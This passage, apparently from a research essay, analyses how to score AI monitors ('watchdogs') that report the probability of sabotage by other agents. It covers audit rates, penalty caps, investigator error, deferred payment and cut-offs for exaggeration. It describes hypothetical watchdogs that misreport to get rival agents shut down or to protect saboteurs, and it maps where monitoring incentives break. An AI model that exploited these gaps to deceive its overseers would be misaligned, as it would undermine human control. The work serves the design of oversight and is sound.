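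For a yes-or-no question, the theorem gives a way to construct a reward rule from any curve that bends upwards over the beliefs from 0 to 1. Each report *r* corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at *r*. The line's height at 1 is the reward if there was a violation, and its height at 0 is the reward if there wasn't. If a watchdog believes the probability of a violation is *p*, its expected reward is the height of its chosen line at *p*. Each line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the expected reward is highest for the line that touches at *p*, which is the one for the honest report. For example, the curve −*p*(1 − *p*) produces the Brier penalty.

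### Choosing a rule for rare and grave violations

The choice of curve matters a lot when violations are rare. A lazy watchdog might report the base rate for each of the million cases, while a diligent one might report 0.9% for the 10,089 cases it finds suspicious and 0.001% for the rest. Both are calibrated. Under the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, the penalty for reporting *r* is −ln *r* if there was a violation and −ln(1 − *r*) if there wasn't. If the company could investigate every case, the total penalties would be as follows.

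| Rule | Lazy watchdog | Diligent watchdog | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 99.99 | 99.20 | 0.8% |
| Logarithmic | 1,021 | 639 | 37% |

Under the Brier rule, the diligent watchdog gains almost nothing from its work. It has identified a group of agents that are 90 times as likely as average to be saboteurs, but the difference between 0.01% and 0.9% is tiny once squared. The logarithmic rule responds to ratios between probabilities, so the watchdog gains much more under it.

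Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference using a result by Schervish. Any well-behaved proper rule for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to a weighted sum of the losses from wrong decisions at every possible intervention threshold. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule weights a threshold *q* by 1 ÷ [*q*(1 − *q*)], so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. If a violation is so harmful that the company should act at a probability of 1%, the logarithmic rule puts more of the incentive near that threshold than the Brier rule does. The company could also design a rule that gives most of its weight to thresholds between, say, 0.1% and 10%.

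However, logarithmic penalties have no upper limit. A watchdog that reports a probability of 0 for a real violation incurs an infinite penalty, which would outweigh everything else in its record. If the company forbids reports below one in a million, the largest penalty for a miss is 13.8, and honest reporting is still optimal for any belief within the permitted range.

Another option is to score each watchdog by the percentage by which its Brier penalty improves on the base-rate forecast's, which meteorologists call a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is, although the benefit of gaming them becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the base-rate forecast's penalty is safe, because the watchdog's report can't affect the amount subtracted.

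### Investigating cases at random

Both rules need an outcome, and the company can establish one only by investigating. Suppose it picks a share *v* of cases at random, charges the Brier penalty in those and charges nothing in the others. The average penalty becomes

v(r − p)² + vp(1 − p)

An honest report still minimizes the expected penalty, however small *v* is, but the extra expected penalty for a misreport shrinks to *v*(*r* − *p*)². To restore the original incentive, the company has to make its penalties 100 times larger if *v* is 1%, and 5,000 times larger if it can investigate only 200 cases in a million.

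Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same correction for groups of language models that state how confident they are in their answers, so that a coordinator can choose among them. They audit a random sample of answers, including ones the coordinator didn't choose, and divide each audited score by the probability of an audit, *v*. The average payment then doesn't depend on *v*, but the variance of payments grows roughly in proportion to 1/*v*.

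That variance makes the watchdog slow to learn. Suppose it must learn from its penalties to report 0.3 rather than 0.2 in cases where 0.3 is correct. Reporting 0.3 lowers its penalty by an average of 0.01 per case. If the company investigates every case, it takes about 340 cases for this average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common test for telling a real difference from luck. If the company investigates 1% of cases and multiplies the penalties by 100, it takes about 34,000 cases. That is still about 340 investigations, because larger penalties restore the average incentive without adding information about which reports were right.

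Developers often cap large rewards and penalties to keep training stable, and a cap can destroy the incentive to be honest. If *v* is 1% and penalties are multiplied by 100, a watchdog that reports 0.3 for a real violation should receive a penalty of 49. If the company caps penalties at 25, the watchdog receives 25 whether it reported 0.3 or 0. Reporting 0 lowers its penalty for harmless cases, so a watchdog that believes the probability is 0.3 does best to report 0. The company should instead keep penalties within the limit by multiplying them by 25 rather than 100. Honesty then stays optimal, but the incentive is a quarter as strong.

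A limit on penalties is costlier when reporters care about more than accuracy. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who grade their own home exams and want high grades. The teacher can retest some of them. In the arrangement that the researchers prove to be the most efficient, a student who claims a grade *t* above a cutoff γ faces a retest with probability

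(t − γ) ÷ (t + ξ)

where −ξ is the worst grade that the teacher may give a cheat. Students who claim γ or less receive γ without a test. With a cutoff of 0.2, the teacher has to retest 75% of the students who claim 0.8 if the worst possible grade is 0, but only 12.5% if it is −4. The proof covers arrangements in which honesty is always a student's best choice and honest students never lose marks. A watchdog that cares only about its accuracy score needs no such minimum rate of checks, but one that gains from the response to its report is in much the same position as these students.

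A watchdog may also dislike uncertainty about its penalty, and the correction for rare investigations adds a lot of uncertainty. When *p* = 0.3 and *v* = 1%, an honest watchdog receives no penalty 99% of the time and a penalty of either 9 or 49 otherwise. A risk-averse watchdog would accept a slightly higher average penalty to avoid the largest ones, so it moves its reports towards 50%. If it minimises the average of the squared penalty, for example, it reports 43% when it believes 30%, and 18% when it believes 1%. The company would then receive many faint suspicions that look like serious accusations.

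Economists have the same difficulty with people. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, note that methods for recovering beliefs from paid reports rest on strong additional assumptions. The company can avoid the problem by turning the size of the penalty into the probability of a fixed penalty. If the Brier penalty in an investigated case is 0.49, the company imposes the fixed penalty with a probability of 49%. Because the watchdog receives either the fixed penalty or none, it wants to make the penalty as unlikely as possible whatever its attitude to risk, and it does that by reporting honestly. However, the added randomness makes its score even noisier.

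How far these results apply to real AI systems is an open question. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek language models, and in one experiment gave them a tool that calculated the average payoff of each report they could make. The models' reports differed from their earlier beliefs by an average of only 0.007 when their only reward was a proper score, and by 0.325 when they also gained from being chosen. The experiment shows that models can respond to payoffs that are described to them when they have a tool to calculate the averages, but it doesn't show that training on rare and noisy penalties would teach them to do so.

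### When the report decides who gets investigated

A company that can investigate 200 cases would mainly choose those with high reported probabilities rather than pick at random. In the example at the start of this section, doing so raised the number of violations found from two to 50. But it also gives the watchdog a way to avoid being scored.

Suppose the company investigates half of the cases that the watchdog reports at 0.1 or above, and 1% of those it reports below 0.1. If the watchdog assigns a 30% probability to an agent being a saboteur, it can report 0.3, or it can report 0.09.

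| Report | Average penalty if investigated | Chance of investigation | Average penalty | After dividing by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 50% | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| 0.09 | 0.254 | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.254 |

Without a correction, the penalty for the false report is about one fortieth of the penalty for the honest one. Any watchdog that is between 10% and about 98% sure of a violation does better, to varying degrees, by reporting just under 0.1. The company would see a record of low probabilities and conclude that its agents were safe.

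As with yes-or-no accusations, the remedy is to divide each penalty by its investigation rate, which doubles penalties in the upper group and multiplies those in the lower group by 100. The average penalty is then 0.21 for the honest report and 0.254 for a report of 0.09, so the watchdog does better by reporting honestly. Zhou and colleagues prove their result only for audit rates set before the report, but the same division works for rates that depend on the report, provided the company knows the exact rate and applies it.

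The remedy works only if every report, including "no violation", has some chance of being checked. If the company never investigates reports below 0.1, the watchdog can avoid all penalties by reporting 0.09 for everyone. A manager looking for savings would probably cut investigations of harmless-looking cases first, since they rarely find anything.

The company must also choose those cases by lottery. Misses sometimes come to light by accident, as several of Anthropic's incidents did, and the company should leave these out of the score unless the lottery would have picked them anyway. Suppose that, besides the 1% of cases it checks at random, the company discovers 10% of violations in the lower group by accident. It then learns of 10.9% of the violations but only 1% of the harmless cases. If it multiplies all of these penalties by 100, it penalizes misses almost 11 times too heavily, and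 a watchdog that puts the probability of a violation at 1% does best to report about 10%. The company should still act on the violations it discovers by accident.

Rewarding confirmed accusations instead of penalising misses can relax the condition. In one of Meir and colleagues' designs, the chance of a retest equals the grade the student claims, so a student who claims 0 never faces one. The design sets the grades for tested and untested students so that the average follows a proper scoring rule. A company could adapt this by charging its watchdog *r*² for each report *r*, investigating with probability *r*, and paying 2 for each violation it confirms. The watchdog's average reward is 2*pr* − *r*², which is highest at *r* = *p*. The watchdog pays and earns nothing for a report of exactly 0, which the company never needs to check.

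If the diligent watchdog reports honestly on the million cases, its probabilities add up to 100, so the company needs only about 100 investigations. No payment is larger than 2, and the incentive is as strong as if the company had investigated every case and charged the Brier penalty. But that incentive is weak for rare violations, as the comparison with the lazy watchdog showed. The 100 investigations would confirm fewer than one violation on average, because most of them go to cases with a 0.9% probability of a violation.

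Rewarding confirmed accusations has other disadvantages. The company still learns almost nothing about the violations the watchdog misses, so it can't tell a month without sabotage from a month in which the watchdog was idle. The watchdog also earns more when there are more violations to report, as do the checkers on the posting platform that Alechina and colleagues studied. If it can influence other agents, it might have an incentive to provoke them into violations.

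### Investigations that reach the wrong answer

So far we have assumed that an investigation always reveals the truth. Investigators of sabotage will sometimes be wrong, and whether that matters depends on the kind of error.

Meir and colleagues also consider retests that measure a student's ability imperfectly. A student who deserves 0.7 may get 0.5 on a bad day and 0.9 on a good one, but will get 0.7 on average. With a quadratic score, such noise adds the same amount to the average penalty whatever the student claims, so honesty is still the best strategy. But the teacher can no longer impose a severe penalty on anyone whose retest differs from the claim, because honest students would suffer too. The designs for noisy retests need more retests, heavier penalties or more generous grades than those for perfect ones. The researchers conjecture that if no grade can be negative, no design does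 better than the crude solution of testing some students and giving the rest full marks.

Errors about sabotage don't average out in this way. Suppose investigators overlook 30% of real violations and wrongly confirm 10% of harmless cases. If an agent has a 1% chance of being a saboteur, the chance that investigators will judge it to be one is 10.6%. The company scores the watchdog against the investigators' verdict, so the watchdog does best by reporting 10.6%.

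If the company knows the two error rates, it can undo the bias. *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, a 2018 paper on scoring without access to the truth, gives the formula. Let *e*₁ be the share of violations that investigators overlook, *e*₀ the share of harmless cases that they wrongly confirm, and *L*₁ and *L*₀ the penalties that the watchdog would pay for its report if the case were truly a violation or truly harmless. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) replaces them with

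penalty if investigators confirm = [(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

penalty if they don't = [(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁)

For a report of 0.3, the ordinary Brier penalty is 0.49 if the accusation is true and 0.09 if it is false. With the error rates above, the penalty becomes 0.69 if investigators confirm the accusation and 0.023 if they don't. If the watchdog's belief is also 0.3, investigators will confirm the accusation with 28% probability, so the average penalty is 0.28 × 0.69 + 0.72 × 0.023, or 0.21, the same as with perfect investigations. As the combined error rates rise towards 100%, the verdict depends less and less on the truth, so the divisor approaches zero and the penalties grow without limit.

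A simpler method with the same effect is to ask the watchdog for the probability that investigators would confirm the accusation, then convert that into a probability of a violation.

Both methods assume that the error rates are the same for every violation, or at least that the watchdog can't tell which violations investigators will overlook, but a good watchdog probably can. If investigators recognise a subtle kind of sabotage only 5% of the time, a watchdog that is certain it has found a case expects a 5% chance of confirmation, lower than the 10% for a harmless agent. Even with the corrected penalties, it does best to report 0. The company would be training its watchdog not to report the violations that its own people can't recognise. To measure the error rates at all, the company would need cases whose answers it already knew.

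The accusation may also influence investigators, who may interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of guilt if they know the watchdog is 90% sure. Suppose they confirm a violation with a probability halfway between the true probability and the reported one. A watchdog that believes a violation is 30% likely then receives an average penalty of 0.21 for reporting honestly, but only 0.15 for reporting 0%, because the lower report makes investigators less likely to find anything. Similarly, a watchdog that believes a violation is 70% likely does best by reporting 100%. Investigators who give the watchdog's report this much weight therefore reward overconfidence.

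*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which studies how to score advisers who write in ordinary language, states the general requirement that an adviser's report must not change the probabilities of the outcomes used to score it. The company can meet this requirement most simply by hiding the watchdog's report from its investigators. That doesn't help if the company has already shut the agent down because of the report, since the planned sabotage then never happens and the accusation looks false. One solution in the paper is to score reports on cases where someone made the decision before reading the report. For example, the company could choose a few agents by lottery and commit to leaving them running under close observation whatever the watchdog reports. It would then be accepting a known risk to score the watchdog fairly, and it might well break its commitment if the watchdog reported a probability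 of 95%.

### Settling old accusations later

The company can settle some accusations later. It can store the logs, the accused model and the watchdog's report, and calculate the score when better tools are available, perhaps ones that can read a model's plans directly from its internal workings. Even a doubtful promise to do this could matter. If the watchdog believes there is a 20% chance that the company will eventually settle and score a case, the effective investigation rate is 20%, a thousand times the rate from investigating 200 cases in a million.

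*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* makes the most detailed case for paying AI systems later. It proposes that people promise large payments to AI systems that cooperate with them despite having conflicting goals. People would pay after solving the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, when checking who had cooperated would take very few resources. The document says it deliberately argues one side to provoke disagreement, and it guesses that the idea is 100 to 1,000 times less important than solving that problem.

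It models the AI system's choice with an inequality. The system cooperates if

U(payment) × P(humans win) > [U(takeover) − U(payment)] × P(its defection makes humans lose)

where U is how much the system values each result. Suppose it values a takeover by AI systems at 1 and the payment at 0.1, thinks humans have a 50% chance of winning, and thinks its own defection has a 1% chance of being decisive. The left side is 0.05 and the right side 0.009, so it cooperates. If it sees only a 10% chance that people will keep their promise, the payment is worth 0.01 to it, the two sides are 0.005 and 0.0099, and it defects. With these figures, it needs to put the chance of payment above about 20%.

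A watchdog has some reason to believe such a promise. Many of the people who made it might still be alive to keep it, and payment would cost a much richer society very little. Keeping it would also be morally right, which should matter to anyone who takes promises seriously. But once people are safe, they no longer need the watchdog's help, so they gain little from paying. By then they may also have changed their minds or lost control of the money to another group. The document suggests that AI companies put the promise in writing where AI systems will read it, set money aside, and build a track record by keeping smaller promises now, such as paying systems that admit to having the wrong goals. An independently controlled fund would probably give a watchdog more reason to believe the promise than a statement would, because payment would depend less on the goodwill of whoever is in charge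 later.

The document would leave the exact payment until later, when people understand the situation better. That may work for a general reward for cooperation, but not for a scoring rule. A watchdog has a reason to report 30% rather than 10% or 60% only if it knows in advance how its payment will depend on the figure. If future judges decide what seems fair, the watchdog will try to look helpful to them instead.

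Deferred payment also distorts the reports if settlement is less likely when the accusation was true, since successful sabotage can do enough damage to prevent payment. Suppose the company will eventually settle 20% of harmless cases but only 10% of violations. A watchdog that assigns a 30% probability to a violation then does best to report about 18%. The distortion is greatest for the most dangerous violations, and if a violation would rule out settlement, the watchdog has no reason to report more than 0. The company could correct for this only if it knew how likely each kind of violation was to prevent payment.

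A promise of later payment can't replace training rewards, because developers have to assign those during training. The promise can influence only a watchdog that already has goals of its own, knows about the promise and cares about what it will receive years later. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* describes this as an advantage for confessions. If developers rewarded a system in training for admitting that it had the wrong goals, it would learn to say so whether or not it was true. Similarly, if they rewarded a watchdog in training for accusations they couldn't check, it would learn to make accusations whether or not they were true.

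## Watchdogs that gain from the shutdown they trigger

Proper scoring rules make honesty the best strategy for a watchdog that cares only about its score. Once the company acts on the watchdog's reports, they can decide whether another AI system keeps running, and the watchdog may care about that too. It may compete with that system for work or computing power, or want it shut down for some other purpose. Training can also create such a preference by accident, for example if the company rewards the watchdog whenever staff follow its advice. The watchdog's outside stake is anything it gains from the response to its report, apart from its score for accuracy.

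A very small stake in a shutdown can be enough to make a watchdog lie. Suppose the company shuts down every agent that the watchdog rates at 10% or above, which is the right threshold if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The watchdog thinks a rival agent has a 5% chance of being a saboteur. By reporting 10% instead, it raises its average Brier penalty by 0.05², or 0.0025. It therefore gains from lying if the shutdown is worth more to it than 1/400 of the largest possible penalty. The added penalty grows with the square of the lie's size, so a small lie adds very little to the average penalty, but near the threshold it is enough to change the decision.

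### Subtracting the stake from the payment

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but he is related to the owner of the hall. Suppose, using invented figures, that the mayor will rent the hall if he reports at least a 50% chance of rain, that he believes the chance is 35%, and that a rental is worth 0.04 to him on the scale of the Brier penalty. Reporting 50% raises his expected penalty by 0.0225, which is less than he gains from the rental, so he lies.

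Boutilier's remedy is to subtract from the forecaster's payment whatever he gains from the mayor's decision. If she deducts 0.04 every time she rents the hall, the forecaster cares only about his score and not about where the ceremony takes place. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor has to promise the deduction, but she doesn't have to tell the forecaster how she will decide.

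For a watchdog, this means a charge for each shutdown its reports cause. The charge resembles the reporting fee that Takáts proposed for banks, but it has to match the watchdog's gain from the shutdown. A watchdog in training can't refuse to take part, whereas a human expert who expects to lose money can, and the decision maker may have to pay a lot to prevent this.

The company does have to know how large the gain is. Boutilier shows that if it knows the value of each decision to the expert only to within δ, the expert can gain up to 2δ by lying, or up to δ if the company sets all its estimates the same way, such as at the middle of each range. He adds that the damage is limited, because experts gain most from lying when the company is almost indifferent between two options.

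That is less reassuring when the threshold is low. Suppose the company's deduction is too small by 0.01. Under the Brier penalty, the watchdog will then exaggerate by up to 10 percentage points to get an agent shut down. If the threshold is 10%, that is enough to shut down nearly every harmless agent. A watchdog that puts the chance of sabotage at 1% still gains from reporting 10%, even though the company loses 0.9 more on average by shutting the agent down than by leaving it alone.

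The company could keep its threshold secret or respond partly at random, so that the watchdog can't be sure a lie will work. Boutilier found that both reduce the incentive to lie without removing it. If the watchdog thinks raising its report from 5% to 10% has a one in five chance of triggering the shutdown, and values the shutdown at 0.04, it gains 0.008 on average from the lie, more than three times what it loses by lying.

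### When the decision determines what anyone can observe

Even an expert with no outside stake may lie if its forecast decides which outcome people get to see. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm pointed this out in 2010, and *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier forecasts gave solar a two in three chance of making a profit and wind a two in five chance. A new expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one in three chance. The company pays the expert for improving on the earlier forecast, but only for the option it chooses, since it never learns how the other would have turned out.

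If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays the expert nothing, because the expert had nothing to add about wind. If the expert claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast. The expert lies because its knowledge earns something only if the company chooses solar, not because it cares about energy.

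A watchdog's forecast of what an agent would do if left running has the same weakness. If the company shuts down every agent rated at 10% or more, it never observes what those agents would have done, so the watchdog can report anything above 10% without being proved wrong. Othman and Sandholm showed that no fixed rule for turning one expert's forecasts into decisions gives that expert a strict incentive to be honest. Chen and colleagues proved that when several experts revise a shared forecast in turn, this incentive requires every option to keep some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts predict. The decision maker must also, in effect, divide the scores by that chance. The condition is almost the same for a single expert.

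The chance can be very small but not zero, so the company must sometimes leave running an agent that it believes is a saboteur. The model also assumes that the experts have no preference between the options. Randomising makes them honest about outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden, but it doesn't offset what a watchdog gains from a shutdown.

The company might ask the watchdog for a recommendation and always follow it. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied what an expert will honestly reveal in that case. They found that if the decision maker scores the expert's forecast of what follows, the expert recommends whatever is easiest to predict. A watchdog scored this way would gain from shutdowns and so favour them. If an agent with a 5% chance of sabotage keeps running, even an honest forecast has an average Brier penalty of 0.0475. If the company shuts the agent down,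 sabotage is impossible, and a forecast of 0 has no penalty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment rule can strictly reward an expert's honesty only about which action is best and how much it is worth on average, setting aside predictions of evidence that the decision maker will see anyway. Also rewarding honesty about the probability of a particular outcome would distort the recommendation. Every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project, so the expert profits when the project goes well.

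A watchdog could hold such a share by bearing a tenth of the company's losses, 0.1 for each needless shutdown and 0.9 for each miss. With no outside stake, it would recommend a shutdown whenever the probability of sabotage was above 10%, as the company wants. If it also gained 0.04 from each shutdown, it would recommend one whenever the probability was above 6%. With the same gain but only a 4% share of the losses, it would recommend shutting down every agent. A larger share therefore reduces the influence of the outside stake, but the company can charge the watchdog only for losses the company discovers, and it discovers few misses. When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that none of them should be able to "short-sell" shares and profit if the project goes badly. A watchdog that wants sabotage to succeed already gains when the project goes badly.

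### A cut-off that allows for exaggeration

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, start from the same kind of expert as Boutilier but rule out the deduction. The overseer in their model can't change how the agent is paid, perhaps because another team fixed the training rewards earlier. It can only choose how its decision depends on the report. In their main application, an AI agent wants permission to act without human review and reports the probability that its action will succeed. If the agent believes *p*, it chooses the report *r* that maximises

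γq(r) − βD(p, r)

Here *q*(*r*) is the probability that the overseer approves after a report of *r*, γ is the value of approval to the agent, *D*(*p*, *r*) is the average extra penalty for reporting *r* instead of *p*, and β is the weight the agent gives to accuracy. For the Brier penalty, *D* is (*r* − *p*)². Only the ratio γ/β matters. It is the value of approval measured in penalties.

The overseer wants to approve every agent above some break-even probability and no agent below it. But honesty is optimal for every agent only if *q* is the same for all reports, meaning the overseer ignores them. The mildest way to take reports into account is to let *q* rise in a straight line. If *q*(*r*) = *r* and γ/β is 0.04, nearly every agent exaggerates by the same 2 percentage points, which anyone reading the reports can subtract. But a straight line treats similar agents similarly, so it can't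 refuse everyone just below the break-even point and approve everyone just above it.

Lovén and Tarkoma proved that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the overseer's best rule is never a straight-line function of the agents' reports. This also excludes rules that ignore the reports, since those are flat lines, so the best rule always leaves some agents better off lying. The overseer's choice of rule causes the exaggeration, and choosing a different proper score doesn't prevent it.

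The overseer can still sort the agents correctly if it allows for the exaggeration. It looks for the report *r*₀ at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would pay as much for exaggerating as approval is worth:

D(break-even probability, r₀) = γ/β

The overseer approves every report at or above a threshold that Lovén and Tarkoma call the reserve report, and refuses the rest. An agent above the break-even probability but below the reserve can gain by exaggerating up to the reserve, because approval is worth more to it than the penalty. An agent below the break-even probability would lose more from the penalty than it would gain from approval, so it reports honestly and accepts the refusal. Under the Brier penalty, the reserve is the break-even probability plus the square root of γ/β. In the paper's example, the break-even probability is 0.4 and γ/β is 0.09, so the reserve is 0.4 +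 0.3 = 0.7.

The reserve doesn't depend on how common good and bad agents are, so a company could calculate it without knowing how often its agents plan sabotage. In Takáts's model, by contrast, the workable fines depend on the share of transactions that are money laundering.

### From permission to accusation

Lovén and Tarkoma's agent asks for approval of its own action, while a watchdog reports on another system. The formula still applies if *p* is the probability of a violation, *q*(*r*) is the probability that the company shuts the accused agent down, and γ is the value of the shutdown to the watchdog. The break-even probability becomes the intervention threshold. In the original model, refusing a request is worth the same to the overseer whatever the agent's true chances are, whereas ignoring an accusation is worse for the company the more likely the accusation is to be true. This difference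 changes how to calculate the threshold but not how the cut-off works.

The model also assumes that the overseer observes the outcome and scores every report against it, which a company with a watchdog usually can't do. The example below extends the model to accusations and partial investigation. Its figures are invented and don't come from the paper.

Let the threshold be 0.1 and γ/β be 0.04, and suppose for now that the company investigates every case. The cut-off is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

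| Watchdog's belief | Cost of reporting 30% | Value of a shutdown | Report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 5% | None |
| 9% | 0.0441 | 0.04 | 9% | None |
| 11% | 0.0361 | 0.04 | 30% | Shutdown |
| 25% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 30% | Shutdown |
| 60% | No need to exaggerate | 0.04 | 60% | Shutdown |

The company shuts down exactly the agents it should, although many of the reports are false. If it had set the cut-off at the threshold itself, a watchdog certain that an agent was harmless would have lost only 0.01 by misreporting and gained 0.04 from the shutdown, so the company would have shut down every agent.

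To get this result, the company has to ignore any report between 10% and 30%, even though it would want to act on an honest report of 20%. A watchdog with this stake never sends such a report, but one without a stake might. A manager who sees a 20% chance of sabotage will be tempted to make an exception, and once the watchdog expects exceptions at 20%, it can get any agent shut down, even a harmless one, by reporting 20%.

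The false reports also hide information from the company. A watchdog that believes 11% and one that believes 29% both report 30%, so the company can't tell which case to investigate first and can't use a higher threshold for a harsher response. Lovén and Tarkoma accept exaggeration when the report is used only to decide on approval. They say it needs correcting when someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score. A company that uses its watchdog's probabilities to choose investigations is more like the clinician.

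Lovén and Tarkoma show that a gradual rule sorts just as well as an abrupt one if the probability of acting rises steeply enough. In this example, the company could never act at 20%, always act at 30%, and raise the probability evenly in between. If the rise is slightly too gradual, the loss is small because it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

### When the company investigates few cases

If the company investigates only a share *v* of cases and doesn't raise the penalties to compensate, the watchdog's average penalty for a false report is multiplied by *v*. The stake is then effectively 0.04 ÷ *v*, so the cut-off has to rise.

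| Share investigated | Effective stake | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 4.5% | 0.89 | None |
| 2% | 2.00 | None |

Below about 4.9%, no cut-off sorts the cases correctly, because a watchdog exactly at the threshold would gain even from claiming certainty, and the company cannot demand a higher report than that. At 4.5%, only watchdogs that believe the probability is above 5.7% claim certainty, so the company shuts down some agents it should leave alone, those with a probability between 5.7% and 10%. Below 4%, every watchdog gains from claiming certainty, including one that knows the agent is harmless.

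Dividing each penalty by *v* brings the cut-off back to 0.3, but a limit on penalties may rule this out. If the company investigates 1% of cases and can multiply penalties by only 25 instead of the 100 needed, the effective stake is 0.16 and the cut-off is 0.5. If it investigates 200 cases in a million and doesn't raise the penalties at all, the effective stake is 200, and no cut-off comes close to working.

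The logarithmic rule avoids this in theory, because claiming certainty about an agent that turns out to be harmless carries an infinite penalty. Lovén and Tarkoma note that a cut-off always exists under that rule. In practice, a company would cap the penalty, which nearly removes the advantage. If it forbids reports closer than one in a million to 0 or 1, and scales the penalty so that the largest is 1, as with Brier, a cut-off exists down to an investigation rate of about 4.6% instead of 4.9%. Whether a cut-off exists depends on how the largest penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, compares with the value of the shutdown.

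When no cut-off works, the company can still sort the cases by responding less often. Lovén and Tarkoma show that an overseer can approve claims of certainty with some fixed probability and refuse everything else. At an investigation rate of 2%, the company in the example would shut down 40.5% of the agents that the watchdog called certain saboteurs. Because a claim of certainty might not lead to a shutdown, it is worth less to the watchdog, which gains from making it only if it believes the probability of sabotage is above 10%. But the company would leave running nearly six in ten of the agents it ought to shut down, chosen at random.

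All these figures assume that a shutdown doesn't make an accusation harder to investigate. The watchdog exaggerates only to get a shutdown, so the risk of an investigation after the shutdown is what deters it. If revoking an agent's access makes it impossible to find out what the agent would have done, the watchdog risks nothing by exaggerating, however many other cases the company investigates.

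### Misjudging the stake

The company has to know γ/β to set the cut-off, just as Boutilier's mayor has to know what the forecaster gains. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that both quantities depend on the agent's training and that the cut-off is only as accurate as the estimate of their ratio. In the example with full investigation, a cut-off of 0.3 gives the following results.

| True stake | Agents that the company shuts down |
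|---|---|
| 0 | Those at 30% or above |
| 0.01 | Those at 20% or above |
| 0.04 | Those at 10% or above |
| 0.09 or more | All of them |

The company shuts down every agent if it underestimates the stake by a little more than half, and it ignores honest warnings if it overestimates the stake. A watchdog's stake probably also varies from case to case. It may want one rival gone and have no interest in the other 999,999 jobs, in which case no single cut-off works for all of them, and the company would have to know which agent the watchdog wants shut down.

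A watchdog may also want to prevent a shutdown, perhaps to protect a saboteur or because training has taught it that people dislike costly interruptions. Lovén and Tarkoma's agent always wants approval, but the same reasoning applies in reverse, so the company would lower its cut-off below the threshold to allow for understatement. A low threshold leaves little room for this. If the threshold is 0.1 and preventing a shutdown is worth 0.04 to the watchdog, the company would need a cut-off of 0.1 − 0.2, which is less than zero. Even if the company shuts down every agent with a report above 0, a watchdog that believes the probability is below 20% will report 0.

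With a threshold of 10% and full investigation, a cut-off still works when the watchdog has a stake of up to 0.81 in causing a shutdown, but only up to 0.01 in preventing one. This imbalance grows as violations become rarer and graver, because grave violations call for low thresholds. A watchdog that wants to hide a small chance of catastrophe has to understate it by only a few percentage points.

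### Starting with cheap, reversible steps

The company can also make the response less valuable to the watchdog. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest making permission to act less rewarding or giving accuracy more weight in training. Either change reduces the exaggeration without affecting which requests the overseer grants. Similarly, a company could grade its response to a watchdog, so that an accusation first triggers a mild, reversible measure and harsher ones require other evidence.

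Suppose the company responds to an accusation by suspending the agent's write access to the safety tests for a day instead of shutting the agent down. If this prevents the same sabotage but the company loses only 0.1 when the agent is harmless, the threshold for acting falls from 10% to about 1.1%. If the watchdog gains a sixteenth as much from a rival's suspension as from its permanent shutdown, the stake falls from 0.04 to 0.0025. If the company investigates every case, the cut-off is then about 6%, compared with 30% for a shutdown. The company can act on much weaker suspicions, and it has a day to look for evidence.

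If the watchdog can extend the suspension by repeating its accusation, one lie may benefit it as much as a shutdown would, so the company should score each renewal as a new report. The company should also base any shutdown on what investigators find. If they wrongly confirm one in ten accusations against harmless agents, the chance of a shutdown after a false accusation adds only 0.004 to the watchdog's stake.

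If investigators usually recognise sabotage, a watchdog protecting a real saboteur has almost as much to lose by reporting honestly when the company suspends and investigates the agent as when it shuts the agent down at once. Graded responses therefore work better against false accusations than against silence. They also need a step that causes little disruption but still stops the sabotage. Taking away an agent's access to the safety tests, for example, won't stop it from copying itself to an outside server.

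### Scoring reports that the company doesn't act on

Lovén and Tarkoma note that the watchdog becomes fully honest again if the response doesn't depend on its report, but then there is no point in having a watchdog. A compromise, much like the one in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, is to ignore the report in a few randomly chosen cases and score the watchdog only on those. Armstrong and O'Rorke called such a system a counterfactual oracle (an oracle is an AI that only answers questions) because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

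For each job, the company would hold a lottery that the watchdog can't observe. If the job is drawn, a computer seals the watchdog's report, the company treats the agent as it would have without the report, and investigators later establish the truth and score the report. Otherwise, the company reads the report and acts on it but doesn't score it. This removes the difficulty that Othman and Sandholm described, because the company observes what an agent does when no report has led to a shutdown.

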